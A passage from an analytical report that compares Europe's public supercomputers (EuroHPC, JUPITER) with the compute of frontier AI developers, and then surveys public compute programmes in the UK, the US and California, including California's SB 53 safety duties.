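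Private members had promised €900 million for the same period but had contributed only €2.8 million. The auditors attributed the shortfall more to the funding rules than to the companies. Projects to buy supercomputers or set up AI factories make up about 70% of EuroHPC's activities, and private members cannot take part in them. They can contribute only through a small class of innovation grants. The auditors had raised the same problem in previous years.

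Evidence on how fully people use the machines is patchy. Cineca's *Hardware Utilization* reports average utilisation of about 73% in 2025, with the machines available 95% of the time. Some idle time is unavoidable on a shared computer because the scheduling software has to hold chips back until enough are free for a large job. The averages also combine Leonardo with an older cluster and a cloud service, so they do not show how busy Leonardo's AI chips were. Demand for AI is clear, however, as projects that study or use it received the largest share of Cineca's computing resources of any field.

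Small firms can now get quick, free access to the supercomputers, which helps those that could not afford a commercial cluster. According to the Commission, most member states had no contact point where a local business could ask about supercomputing before EuroHPC. The programme has since set up 33 national centres that offer advice in local languages.

Much less has been published on how many firms use the computers. EuroHPC's five-year account counts projects and hours without separating companies from universities. The Commission's evaluation reports that small and medium-sized firms made up 10.2% of participants in EuroHPC's calls under the current research programme, down from 14.3% under the previous one. Those calls fund research projects, though, so the fall does not show that fewer small firms are running jobs on the machines. The figures also predate the AI factories. The European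 Court of Auditors' *2026+ Work Programme* schedules a report for 2027 on whether EU investment in AI and supercomputing is helping the European AI industry to grow. That report should provide a better test than counts of sites or hours.

### Language models from public machines

European teams have trained a series of language models on EuroHPC computers. Most are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A common rule estimates training compute from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words in the training text:

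training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

EuroLLM-9B has about 9 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 4 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training this model took about 2 × 10^23 operations. The same rule gives estimates for three other models trained on LUMI and MareNostrum 5.

| Model | Developer | Machine | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated operations |
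|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B | Silo AI and the University of Turku, Finland | LUMI | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-9B | European universities and companies | MareNostrum 5 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10^23 |
| TildeOpen | Tilde, Latvia | LUMI | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 4 × 10^23 |
| ALIA-40B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5 | 40 billion | Over 9 trillion | 2 × 10^24 |

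Even ALIA-40B, the largest of the four, reached only about a fifth of the AI Act's threshold. These projects had different aims from those of frontier developers. EuroLLM covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, while Tilde concentrated on Baltic and eastern European languages, which have relatively little text online. Public funding makes sense for languages with too few speakers to attract much commercial investment.

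When EuroLLM-9B came out in December 2024, its developers presented it as the best open European model of its size and reported results close to those of Google's similarly sized Gemma 2. This was a respectable result for a publicly supported team, but both models were small, and the most capable models of the time were far ahead of them.

In 2023, EuroHPC and the Commission also launched a competition, the AI Grand Challenge, which gave four start-ups a total of €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. Tilde used its award to train TildeOpen. Another winner was the French company Lingua Custodia, now called Dragon LLM.

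Dragon LLM's first model using its new design has 3.6 billion parameters, and the company plans larger versions. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* says that the design matches leading models with a third of the computing power, and that the model can serve twice as many users as comparable models on the same hardware. If so, the design would be useful to hospitals or ministries that want to run AI on ordinary servers. However, these claims do not establish how Dragon compares with current models, because the announcement names neither the rival models nor the tests, and the Commission was promoting a company it had supported.

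OpenEuroLLM is a larger collaboration of 20 universities, companies and computing centres. It began in February 2025 with a budget of about €37 million and aims to produce open models for all the EU's official languages. Its partners include several EuroHPC hosts, so it can combine teams that previously trained separate national models. The budget pays for researchers and data work, while most of the computing comes through supercomputer allocations.

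It is much harder to find out how widely organisations use these models than how developers trained them. Download counts are a poor guide, because one user may download a model many times and another may install it once for a whole ministry. One clear commercial success was Silo AI, which had helped to train Poro and which the American chipmaker AMD bought in 2024 for about $665 million. Public computing had helped a European team gain valuable experience, but it gave the EU no say over who later owned the company.

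### Frontier developers and EuroHPC

In its 2026 regulation, the Council of the European Union described the processors in Europe's most advanced AI factories as "capable of developing mainly middle-range AI models". It expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories have. The EU intends to close some of that gap with later, larger ventures, the EUROPA project and the AI gigafactories.

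Mistral AI, the French company that became Europe's best-known model developer, is the closest to a frontier developer of any company that has used EuroHPC. When it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo for computing resources and help. It also thanked CoreWeave, an American cloud company, so Leonardo was not its only source of compute. Mistral was then a few months old, and early access to scarce chips may have helped it more than the same hours would help an established company.

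The release is also a small example of public compute without safety leverage. Mistral, a promising developer, received public computing help and still decided for itself which safeguards to include. It stated that the instruction-following version of the model did "not have any moderation mechanism". A model with 7 billion parameters posed little severe risk in 2023, so there may have been no strong reason to demand more safeguards. The case doesn't show whether Mistral would have accepted a safety condition.

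The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit research organisation, also trained a version of its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on LUMI and published the training data and code. This let outside researchers study how the model had learned, which is useful for safety research. But the institute had planned to publish this material anyway, and OLMo was not a frontier model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have trained a frontier model on a EuroHPC machine. Nationality is part of the reason, but a foreign company's European subsidiary might be eligible, because EuroHPC's general rules admit applicants established or located in an eligible country. Particular calls can be narrower. Scale is a bigger obstacle, because a developer would need about ten of the largest Large Scale grants on Leonardo to reach even 10^25 operations, and would have to share the machine with climate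 scientists and start-ups.

EuroHPC has therefore had little to offer frontier developers in exchange for safer conduct, and it has not asked for such conduct in its general terms. No frontier developer is known to have added a safeguard, run a further test or delayed a release to obtain EuroHPC time.

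## How much compute frontier developers use and how much the public owns

EuroHPC can bargain only with the capacity it has, so it matters how its machines compare with those that frontier developers already use. Chips differ in speed, so analysts measure capacity in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines one H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, meaning that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Developers often train at 16-bit precision, which roughly halves an H100's speed to about 10^15 operations a second.

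JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 processors. Each combines an H100-class AI chip with a conventional processor, so JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s.

### The largest private sites

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more computing power than any other known AI data centre, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranked it first in November. Epoch AI had projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a larger power supply for Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts against 946 for Colossus 2. The two rankings differ because some chips do more work per watt.

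| Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC and German partners | 24,000 | 1 |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 (April 2026) | 1.3 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 (November 2026) | 3 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 130,000 (January 2026) | 5 |
| Prometheus, US | Meta | 760,000 (May 2026) | 32 |
| Colossus 2, US | SpaceX | 1.1 million (July 2026) | 46 |

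The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and the other private figures come from the same Epoch AI dataset as the Colossus 2 figure. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements, and often infers a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. It says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors of that size could reverse the order of JUPITER and Sines but would barely narrow the gap with Colossus 2.

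Although Sines is in Europe, Microsoft uses the chips there. By late 2027 the site should hold about 470,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 20 times as many as JUPITER.

The gap between JUPITER and the largest private site has also grown quickly. When JUPITER reached full capacity in November 2025, the largest private site was Microsoft's Fairwater centre in Atlanta, with about 370,000 H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as JUPITER. Within a year, that ratio had tripled.

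### What the leading developers use in total

A developer spreads its work over many sites, so its total capacity can be larger than that of any single site. Epoch AI estimated the compute that five developers used for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Multiple of JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 73 |
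| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 66 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 50 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 42 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 26 |

The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because only OpenAI, of the five, has published its capacity over time in units of power. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing power grew even more, about 17-fold, because its chips also improved. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use chips for advertising, search and cloud customers, and outsiders have to guess the split.

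These totals are a year old, and the developers have kept buying. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That three-month figure is roughly what EuroHPC, Europe's main public programme, invests in supercomputers and AI factories over seven years (about €10 billion), though the comparison is loose because Anthropic mostly rents its compute and EuroHPC mostly buys it.

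### National and public shares

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use.

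The 71% counts compute by owner, so it includes an American company's data centre in Ireland. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) counted by location and found about 75% of recorded performance in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else, including the whole EU. Companies owned about 80% of the total, up from 40% in 2019. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI compute. Governments usually announce their supercomputers and companies often don't, so the true public share is probably smaller than the remaining 20%.

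More recent data on the biggest sites show a similar American lead. Three of the top 60 sites were Chinese in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). This probably understates China's total, because Epoch AI, which collected the data, has more trouble finding small data centres than large ones.

The four largest working machines in EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, have an estimated total of just under 40,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision. That is less than half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2023. Three of them, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, have about 30,000 AI processors, but most are older and slower than an H100, so they account for only 13,000 or 14,000 of the total. The fourth machine, JUPITER, provides the rest.

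Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts all AI chips sold through 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. By that estimate, the four machines hold just under 0.2% of the world's AI compute, and JUPITER alone holds about 0.12%. EuroHPC plans a fivefold increase, which would bring the total to nearly 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now.

### One training run on JUPITER

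Such a small share may still give a jurisdiction leverage, because a single training run needs much less compute than a developer's whole fleet provides. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

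JUPITER could carry out a run of that size. Training rarely keeps chips at full speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. With 24,000 processors, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that in practice, the machine performs

24,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^18 operations a second

and the run takes

10^26 ÷ (9.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.04 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 120 days

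A training run of 10^26 operations would take JUPITER, Europe's largest public machine, about 120 days at 40% utilisation, or 160 days at 30%. Training at 8-bit precision could cut the 120 days to about 60, but makes it harder to preserve accuracy. A run of 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, would take 12 days at 40% utilisation. JUPITER could therefore train a model on the scale of many of this year's Claude models if nobody else used it for four months. If the climate scientists and start-ups who share it gave up a quarter of its hours, the 120-day run would take about 16 months.

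Kaplan's figure is a ceiling for most models, but some may have used far less or more. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's statement that many of the models used "considerably less", and adds that the company's count includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5.0, which would take JUPITER a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, which would take JUPITER 20 months.

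A model's operation count can also leave out work its developer did on other models. For example, developers often train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, and a newcomer without the larger model would have to build one or find a substitute.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Announcements of public AI projects often give a model's size in parameters, which is a poor guide to the compute needed to train it. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a small routing component selects a few of the model's many specialised blocks of parameters for each token. Only the parameters used for each token count towards training compute.

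Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe a particular model. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations

JUPITER could do this in just over four days. Using all 400 billion parameters in the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 operations, ten times too many, and would wrongly put the model above the AI Act's threshold. Spain's ALIA-40B, which uses all of its 40 billion parameters for every token, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. The hypothetical model has ten times as many parameters as ALIA-40B but needs less than twice the compute.

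Total parameters still matter for serving a model, because the chips must hold all of them in memory. At one byte each, 400 billion parameters fill the memory of five 80-gigabyte H100s, and processing users' requests takes additional memory.

The formula covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It omits reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of a model's capability.

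### What a developer needs besides the final run

Developers have published very little about how they divide their compute. The available estimates cover different firms and periods, and some measure spending while others measure the amount of compute.

| Developer and period | Total being divided | Estimated division |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending on research compute | 10% final training runs, 90% experiments and other research |
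| OpenAI, 2025 | All compute | About half research and training, half serving users |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending on compute | About 60% research and training, 40% serving users |
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | Research compute | About 6% safety work; about 12% research driven by AI |

The two Anthropic categories in the last row may overlap. The 2025 figures for Anthropic come from Epoch AI, which used press reports of $4.1 billion spent on research and training compute and inferred a further $2.7 billion for serving users. EconoTimes reported the July figures.

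#### Experiments

Experiments take most of the research compute. If a public team used the same proportion of its compute for experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need about three years on JUPITER in addition to its 120-day training run. If the run instead took 22.6% of the compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for the Chinese company MiniMax, the whole programme would take about a year and a half. The MiniMax figure is probably a better guide for a European newcomer, because followers can skip some experiments by copying what leaders publish.

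#### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, the developer has the model attempt many problems, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. An automatic checker or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, which usually keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. The 40% utilisation in the JUPITER example is therefore optimistic for this stage.

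Kaplan's data suggest how much reinforcement learning can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Anthropic ran the tests under varying conditions, so small differences may mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large. A public team that reproduced a frontier developer's pretraining and stopped there would have a much weaker model than the developer's.

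Good reinforcement learning requires thousands of well-designed tasks with reliable checkers. Developers build or buy these, and a supercomputing centre doesn't normally have them.

#### Serving users

OpenAI used around half of its compute to serve users in 2025, or roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year if the split held. A European public service would have far fewer users than ChatGPT and could run on far less compute. But chips used to serve users can't train the next model at the same time, so JUPITER's operators would have to choose between the two.

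#### Safety work

Safety takes a small share of a very large total. Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used 60% for research and training, and 6% of that for safety, then safety work occupied

1.19 million × 0.60 × 0.06 ≈ 43,000 H100-equivalents

This estimate combines figures from different dates and treats spending as capacity, so it could easily be wrong by half. Even so, one developer's safety research probably uses about as much compute as all of JUPITER provides, so a public body could not expect to repeat all of a developer's safety work.

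#### Staff, data and unpublished methods

Compute accounted for about 70% of Anthropic's estimated $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025. The remaining $2.9 billion or so paid for staff, data and everything else. OpenEuroLLM's budget, which excludes most of its computing, is about €37 million. Even with free supercomputer time, such a team has far less to spend on staff, data and other needs than a frontier developer does.

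Unpublished methods may be the hardest gap to fill. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redacted information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest in secrecy and may overstate what rivals would gain. Still, its low operation counts are hard to explain unless it has better methods than outsiders do.

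Nesov, a forum commenter, guesses that techniques which became available in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive. If this is right, a public team without those techniques would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match a model that Anthropic could train with 10^26, so training on JUPITER would take a year instead of four months.

### How the gap changes over time

Better methods and cheaper chips steadily reduce the cost of a given level of capability. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of the saving comes from newer chips, which an existing supercomputer doesn't have, but better software helps old machines too, so JUPITER will be able to train and run better models in 2028 than it can now.

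Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs barely grow. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. backslashN concludes that smaller training runs undermine plans to control AI by monitoring the largest clusters. A frontier-scale run that fits on JUPITER, a publicly owned supercomputer, also fits on many private machines, so a developer that dislikes the public owner's terms can use one of those instead.

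Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some developers have recently relied less on larger training runs, but they are still expanding their computing capacity. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a public machine that matched the record when it opened would have about 3% of the record computing power three years later.

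World capacity is growing quickly too. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. New capacity has grown more slowly, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, with the computing power of chips sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total will eventually grow at a similar rate.

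#### A public facility opening in 2028

Suppose, for illustration, that a facility such as one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories opens at the end of 2028 with 100,000 processors, each five times as fast as an H100. With the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, it would be about 20 times the size of JUPITER and could complete a run of 10^26 operations in roughly six days.

World capacity was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Three years of growth at 2.5-fold a year would bring it to

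20.2 million × 2.5³ ≈ 316 million

The new facility would hold about 0.16% of that, compared with JUPITER's 0.12% at the end of 2025. At Emberson's faster rate, the facility's share would be only 0.07%. A machine 20 times larger than Europe's current best would therefore do little more than maintain Europe's share.

Growth may well slow. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and accelerating construction further would require dramatic economic changes. If world capacity only doubled each year, the facility's share would be about 0.3%.

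Construction plans provide a check that doesn't depend on extending a trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site in the last quarter of 2028, ten times as many as the imagined public facility would have. This implies that the largest sites will grow more slowly than doubling every seven months, although companies may yet announce bigger ones. In late 2025, Epoch AI also estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, five times what the public facility would have.

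The facility's half a million H100-equivalents would be a substantial offer to a developer below the top tier. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five in Epoch AI's estimates, used about 615,000 at the end of 2025. However, public bodies would buy only part of a gigafactory's time, and the offer would lose value each year unless they kept paying for new chips.

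## Public compute programmes outside the EU

The EU buys supercomputers and allocates time on them, but other governments use different approaches. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, sorts public programmes into four types. Some governments own general-purpose scientific machines, some own machines built for AI, and some support networks of smaller regional facilities. Others own no machines and subsidise time on commercial computers.

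The table compares ten programmes. Capacities are in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision unless a number of chips is given, and most are estimates from published chip counts. Where no late-2026 figure is available, the table gives the latest one and its date.

| Programme | Who owns the machines | Delivered | Promised | Who gets the time | Safety in the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Research Resource | Universities, with state funding | 5,300 in Bristol, plus Zenith in Cambridge | 20 times the 2025 level by 2030 | UK researchers, small firms, public bodies | Safety research is a listed purpose |
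| US National AI Research Resource | Agencies, universities and companies | 5,000 (2025) | Wider access through a new operations centre | US researchers and teachers | Trustworthy AI is a research theme |
| US Energy Department | Federal government | 110,000 on paper | 110,000 newer Nvidia chips at one laboratory (announced 2025) | Scientists and weapons laboratories | No general condition known |
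| California's CalCompute | Nobody yet | None | A plan due by 1 January 2027 | Researchers and start-ups | "Safe" AI is a stated aim |
| Switzerland's Alps | ETH Zurich | 10,800 | No comparable expansion known | Mainly scientists | None known |
| Canada | Universities and companies | University clusters | C$2 billion programme | Researchers and firms | None known |
| India | Private cloud companies | 38,000 chips of mixed types (2025) | Further purchases | Start-ups, universities, firms | Ban on resale; no model-safety rule known |
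| Japan's ABCI 3.0 | A national research institute | 6,100 | No comparable expansion known | Researchers and companies | None known |
| South Korea | The state, through cloud companies | 13,000 chips bought in 2025 | 50,000 chips by 2030 | Researchers and domestic developers | None known |
| United Arab Emirates | State-backed G42, and Microsoft | Licences for 26,000 held by Microsoft (2025) | A 5-gigawatt campus | Largely American companies | US rules on security and use |

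### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK programme started with a close link to AI safety. The government announced £300 million for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) on the first day of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* by UKRI, the country's main public research funder. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an excerpt from the grant terms for the Isambard-AI supercomputer, lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes. It also names the government taskforce that later became the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as an intended user.

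Isambard-AI has about 5,300 Nvidia GH200 processors, just over a fifth as many as JUPITER. At 40% utilisation, the whole machine would take about 55 days to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and about 18 months for one of 10^26. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* set September 2024 as the target for full operation, but the machine opened in July 2025. It still opened less than two years after the grant started, which is quick for a large public project.

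Zenith has replaced Dawn, Isambard-AI's smaller partner in Cambridge. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as the two systems open to users. Zenith opened in June 2026 and consists of two AMD-powered systems, which ranked 67th and 68th in that month's TOP500, according to the trade publication Capacity. A third machine, Sunrise, belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority and is used for fusion research, according to ITPro.

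Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government says small firms can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours for work on products they have not yet launched. A June 2026 call, reposted by Startup Networks, offered scientific projects up to 1.4 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI. That is enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice what EuroHPC's largest industrial grant provides on Leonardo but only a fifth of the AI Act's threshold.

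The consultancy London Economics evaluated the programme's first stage for the government. According to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026), it called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" and counted 414 projects from 43 universities. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs of strain as the government's Sovereign AI fund began giving compute time to start-ups.

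A companion study by the consultancy Technopolis is harder to accept. Salmon reports its estimates that the UK needs 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's demand for advanced compute. Isambard-AI would supply about 46 million hours a year if it ran continuously, which is 0.1% of the lower estimate. The 15% figure probably reflects a survey that over-represented users of national facilities. The demand estimate also looks too high, since meeting it would take about four million H100s running all year, a fifth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

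#### The expansion plan

The government wants AIRR to reach 420 exaflops by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity*. An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second. The figure appears to use 8-bit arithmetic and a technique that skips zeros, which lets an H100 reach about 4 × 10^15 operations a second. On that basis, the target is

(420 × 10^18) ÷ (4 × 10^15) ≈ 105,000 H100-equivalents

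This would be more than four times JUPITER's capacity, and about a tenth of what Colossus 2 had in July 2026.

The largest planned addition is a £750 million supercomputer designed mainly for running models. *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice from the UK's science department (DSIT), invited organisations to offer a site. Up to 10 megawatts should be working in early 2028, and 20–30 megawatts in the 2029–30 financial year. At Colossus 2's ratio of roughly 1,160 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 30 megawatts would support about 35,000 with today's chips. The UK therefore needs much more efficient chips, further machines or both to meet the 2030 target. A separate national supercomputer in Edinburgh, for which the government has promised up to £750 million, will serve science more broadly.

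#### What the UK can ask of developers

The department will keep control of who uses the £750 million machine, so it could add safety conditions later. In its notice, it asks potential hosts about cybersecurity but does not mention testing the models that users build. The government has also given safety less prominence when allocating existing capacity. A UK government call for short projects on Isambard-AI prioritised fundamental AI research, biology, materials, and defence and national security.

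Isambard-AI is of little use to a frontier developer. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* prohibit commercial use and require users to share useful results with the public, so a company could not build its next product on the machine, whatever safety promises it made. Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, used about 300 times Isambard-AI's capacity at the end of 2025.

The government is also accepting help from frontier developers. In October 2026 it announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). That is close to the £250 million that Salmon gives for AIRR's whole first stage. The credits may be very useful for public health, but they make the government more reliant on companies whose models it also tests.

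### Federal programmes in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes a partnership with 26 companies and non-profit organisations. Federal laboratories contribute supercomputer time, while firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia donate cloud credits and other resources.

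Nagar and Eaves put the capacity of the US National AI Research Resource pilot at 3.77 exaflops, or about 5,000 H100s, and consider it too small to meet the needs of the country's researchers. The pilot, led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), made "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" an early research theme, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. The credits help academics study models they could not otherwise afford to use. But because companies can withdraw the credits they donate, NSF has little power to bargain with them over safety.

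Congress has never funded the full version that a federal task force proposed. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* reports that the task force estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. NSF has instead expanded the programme in smaller steps. In September 2026 it created an operations centre to be run by the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). A month earlier, NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs.

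*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as funding for AI in science rises.

#### The Energy Department

The Energy Department owns far larger machines. El Capitan in California and Frontier in Tennessee were the world's two most powerful publicly ranked supercomputers in mid-2026, according to Capacity. The chips in those two machines and Aurora in Illinois have a combined theoretical speed of about 110,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly three times the figure for EuroHPC's four largest machines, but only about 6% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

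Much of that capacity isn't available for training AI models. El Capitan mainly serves the nuclear weapons programme. Researchers compete for time on Frontier and Aurora through schemes such as INCITE, which favours very large scientific calculations. Hyperdimensional adds that Frontier suits simulations but lacks the fast connections needed to train the largest AI models efficiently.

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced two systems at Argonne National Laboratory with a total of 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. It planned to share costs and computing time with private partners on some of its new machines. That would give the department more capacity for its money, but it would also have to agree terms of use with the companies.

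Frontier developers have already worked with the US Department of Energy for reasons other than computing time. In 2025 OpenAI provided a reasoning model for weapons scientists to use on Venado, a secure supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI gained an important customer and did not depend on Venado to train its own models.

Anthropic worked with the department's nuclear security agency to build a classifier, a program that flags dangerous questions about nuclear technology. This added a safeguard, the kind of change that leverage would produce. However, Anthropic chose to take part, and it needed the agency's expert knowledge of which questions were dangerous. Much of that knowledge is classified, so a company could not have obtained it by using more chips.

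### California's CalCompute and its safety law

California has legal power over frontier developers even though it has no public AI supercomputer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. It also placed separate safety duties on frontier developers. Those duties took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before the consortium's plan is due.

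The law defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

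Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and send summaries of their risk assessments for models used internally to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

None of these duties depends on CalCompute, so a developer cannot avoid them by declining public computing time. The CalCompute provisions call for a cluster that advances "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI, but that instruction applies to the cluster's planners, not to developers.

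#### Location and market

California gets part of its power from location. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, with Google and Meta nearby, so the state has authority over their offices and many of their staff. This matters most for the whistleblower protections and the duties on internal use. A developer can avoid a sales rule by leaving the market, but leaving would not free it from a rule about unreleased models if the people who build them work in the state.

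California also has about 39 million residents and one of the world's largest economies. A company that moved its headquarters to Texas would still do business with Californians, and the law's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where a company is based. The state could therefore keep much of its authority after a move, though investigators might find it harder to obtain documents and interview staff.

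New York will be a useful comparison because its RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from January 2027, although the leading companies are based elsewhere. If developers treat the two laws alike, market size and American jurisdiction probably matter more than where a developer is based. New York also has Empire AI, a public-private computing consortium for its universities, which complicates the comparison slightly, but frontier developers don't rely on it.

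CalCompute may have helped win support for SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, combined a public cluster with stricter safety duties, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Nagar and Eaves write that an early version of SB 53 had only two provisions, one of which was CalCompute. Legislators added the duties on developers later. The promise of computing time gave universities and start-ups a reason to support the bill, although nobody has shown that it changed any votes.

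Hyperdimensional opposed a Californian cluster when SB 1047 was under discussion. It argued that the federal government should build the system instead, because states would compete for scarce chips, favour their own researchers and lack experience of running such machines. These are reasonable objections to CalCompute as a research programme, but they don't affect the duties in SB 53, which California can enforce without owning any machines.

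#### How much the law changes

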